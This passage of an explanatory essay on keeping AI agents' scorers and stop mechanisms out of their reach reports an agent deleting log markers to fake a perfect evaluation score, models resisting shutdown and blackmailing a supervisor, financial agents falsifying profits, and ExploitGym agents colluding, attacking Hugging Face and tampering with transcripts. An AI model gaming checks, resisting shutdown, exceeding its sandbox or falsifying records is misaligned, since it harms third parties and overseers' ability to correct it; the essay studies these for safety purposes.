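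Zhang and colleagues report no harmful or malicious behaviour, but one agent interfered with its own evaluation. They had noticed that in long sessions the model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool and made up the output. In a separate experiment, they used the same method to search for agents that didn't do this. The agent's code added special markers to its log whenever it ran a tool, so markers in the model's own text meant that it had only imitated a tool call. Zhang and colleagues told the agents not to change the markers and hid the functions that checked for them.

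Each agent attempted three problems and could earn an average score of up to 2. Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 through genuine improvements. Another scored a perfect 2 after two modifications to the original agent, without solving the problem. It removed the markers from the log, so the checker found nothing.

The factory planner could overwrite the count of finished goods, which was inside its domain. Here, the checker was outside the workspace, but the agent still got a false score because its code wrote the log that the checker read. Designers who want to keep a scorer out of an agent's reach therefore also have to protect the evidence the scorer reads.

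It's hard to say whether the agent meant to cheat. A comment in the edited code describes the change as a move to a structured format, and the edit may have been a careless attempt at better logging that happened to earn a high score. The search keeps high-scoring agents whatever the reason for their scores. But Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of cheating more often when they didn't hide the checking functions, which suggests that some of it was deliberate.

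Other agents can change more of their own software. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an agent that changes its own tools while working on a problem. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) discusses two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents might rewrite the program that trains their model, which would let them change its weights too. They also mention the opposite idea of giving a self-improving system an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest.

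### A stopping mechanism within the agent's reach

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested what models do when they can interfere with their own shutdown. Thorstad (2026) describes the design in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thirteen models received a series of mathematics problems and ran a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, a message warned them that running the command again would start a script that shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems.

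The table gives the rates of resistance for the three models that Thorstad calls the most capable.

| Instruction about shutdown | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88–95% | 88–95% | 88–95% |
| A user message telling the model to comply | 0% | 2% | 72% |

Schlatter and colleagues then specified that the model should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task, but Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. When they wrote that this instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction", the rate fell to 2%.

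The results without an instruction are roughly what one would expect from the factory planner's arithmetic. A model trying to solve as many problems as possible can't solve the remaining ones if it shuts down, and nothing in its task counts against interfering with the script. Thorstad also finds these results unsurprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

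He gives four reasons for not drawing larger conclusions. The task involved no significant harm, the results came from a single study of a single task, most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions came from Grok 4, and a team at Google DeepMind found some evidence that clearer instructions can weaken the effect. In that team's tests, three leading models completely stopped resisting when they were told how to shut themselves down, which was to keep requesting the next problem. They also stopped when they were told the reason for the shutdown, that a more capable system would replace them.

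The first two objections are fair, but how much they matter depends on the conclusion being drawn. Thorstad is asking whether people could shut down an AI that was about to cause an existential catastrophe, and mathematics problems provide little evidence about that. The problems provide more evidence about whether it is safe to leave a stopping mechanism where an agent can change it. His third objection doesn't apply to the runs without an instruction, in which all three of his most capable models usually resisted.

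The DeepMind result is the most informative of the four. An agent that valued its own code, like Ring and Orseau's survival agent, should resist more strongly after learning that people plan to wipe and replace it, but these models stopped resisting. They may have been confused about what their instructions required, or they may have cared about the task and expected the replacement to do it better. In the second case, the shutdown would resemble an upgrade that raises the factory planner's output.

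*The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how law should govern the stopping of AI agents, interprets the same experiments less favourably. It reports over 100,000 trials and a maximum resistance rate of 97% for any model, and names five models from OpenAI, xAI and Google in connection with this resistance. It also argues that instructions alone don't secure compliance with a stop command. Models were consistently more likely to resist when Schlatter and colleagues moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), although developers would normally expect the system prompt to carry more authority.

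The results are compatible with both readings. A sentence with the right wording and placement nearly eliminated resistance in these tests, but developers had to find it by trial and error. An engineer who discovers a fault mid-run has no time for this, so it would be better to put the stopping mechanism where the agent can't change it.

Putting the shutdown mechanism outside the agent's workspace works only if the agent also can't influence whoever operates it. In an experiment by Anthropic, Claude 4 worked with fictional company emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and that he was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to *The Law of Stop*, leading models resorted to blackmail in 79% to 96% of such runs. The person who decided on the shutdown was outside the model's workspace,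 but the model tried to change his decision through an ordinary email account.

The same review describes simulated financial agents that faced dismissal. They reported false profits, overwrote the raw data that would have exposed them and denied having done so. The records people needed to correct the agents were inside the workspace.

### A scorer outside the workspace

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures how well agents can attack software. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. An automated scorer outside the workspace determined whether the agent had passed. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

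Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents set up a shared message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on it within five days. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

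METR's finding about the agents' motive is directly relevant to where a scorer should be. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Many had already worked out the right flag without breaking into the target. But after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would help them deceive the scorer.

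OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the flag alone would have been enough. OpenAI writes that in many cases agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the flag, and that this did not improve their scores.

Cohen and colleagues, who designed BoMAI, had warned that an agent acts on its own world-model rather than the designers' diagram. The ExploitGym agents acted on a world-model that included a nonexistent check. OpenAI could not have protected Hugging Face by making the real scorer more secure, because the agents looked elsewhere for information about it.

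Hiding the checking functions made cheating rarer in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it left the ExploitGym agents guessing how they would be checked, and their guesses led them outside their test environment. One likely reason for the difference is that the ExploitGym agents had more opportunity to look elsewhere. They ran for a long time and had reached the internet, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents were weaker and worked under strict time limits with little network access. If so, hiding the checking functions protects a scorer only while agents can't search elsewhere for information about it.

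Unsolved tasks made the problem worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (about 22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that expects honest work to score nothing, and gives no weight to harm elsewhere, has a reason to try any plan that might succeed. OpenAI also found that agents had become more likely to probe their surroundings during an earlier training run, and that training had then rewarded this behaviour.

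At least 20% of the agents in METR's set of transcripts also showed clear interest in tampering with the transcripts of their own actions, so that the scorer would see an acceptable solution. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries as a result. The false entries METR found were all small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. People investigating an agent depend on such records, so tampering meant to fool the scorer could also make the agent harder to correct.

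The message boards may have begun as a form of memory. OpenAI says unauthorised communication often started when one agent left itself a note on an outside system and other agents noticed it. In the table's terms, some of the agent's memory had moved out of its workspace to a place where it could influence other agents and outlast the run that created it. Ending an episode on time gives less protection if its notes are still there when the next one starts.

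OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* similarly warns that small changes to a runtime can greatly change what a model does. Because the rate depends so much on the runtime, the incident doesn't provide a general rate of misbehaviour for these models.

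METR is cautious about its own account. Its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and relied on AI agents to read most of the material. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

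OpenAI is changing the stopping rule both inside and outside the model. It is training models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken, which puts part of the rule in the weights. Outside the model, monitors that read its written reasoning can now trigger alarms that alert staff. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which were not running on this evaluation, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

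### What these agents' goals are about

Nobody has shown that any of these agents has a local goal, or even one settled goal. Developers describe a task in words, and training shapes how the model responds, but neither step produces a formula like the factory planner's. An agent's behaviour usually doesn't reveal its goal either, as Xu and Hubinger argued.

An ExploitGym agent's goal might have been to break into its target program (a small part of the environment), to get a passing score, or to help other agents. Any of these goals could have led the agent to the message board when the task was impossible. The agents that kept attacking Hugging Face after finding the flag seem to have wanted a passing score. But METR describes agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the group. Other agents read the message board,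 called the attack unethical and refused to join. OpenAI adds that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that the group might find useful.

The agents' written reasoning provides more evidence than their actions, and METR's finding about motive relies on it. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* cautions that such reasoning can be a plausible story the model produces after the fact. There is some reason to trust it here, because the agents that sought to falsify records of their actions showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning. METR's investigators aren't sure why, but think the agents may have learned in training that scorers don't look at the reasoning.

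Good behaviour is equally hard to interpret. GPT-5's rate of resistance fell to 0% when a user message told it to allow the shutdown. A model that gave no weight to its own machine would behave this way, but so would one that simply followed the instruction. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues could distinguish such cases in their grid of rocks and diamonds because they had written each agent's scoring rule. A comparable test of a local goal would need an agent that is as capable as a present-day language model and has a scoring rule people can read.
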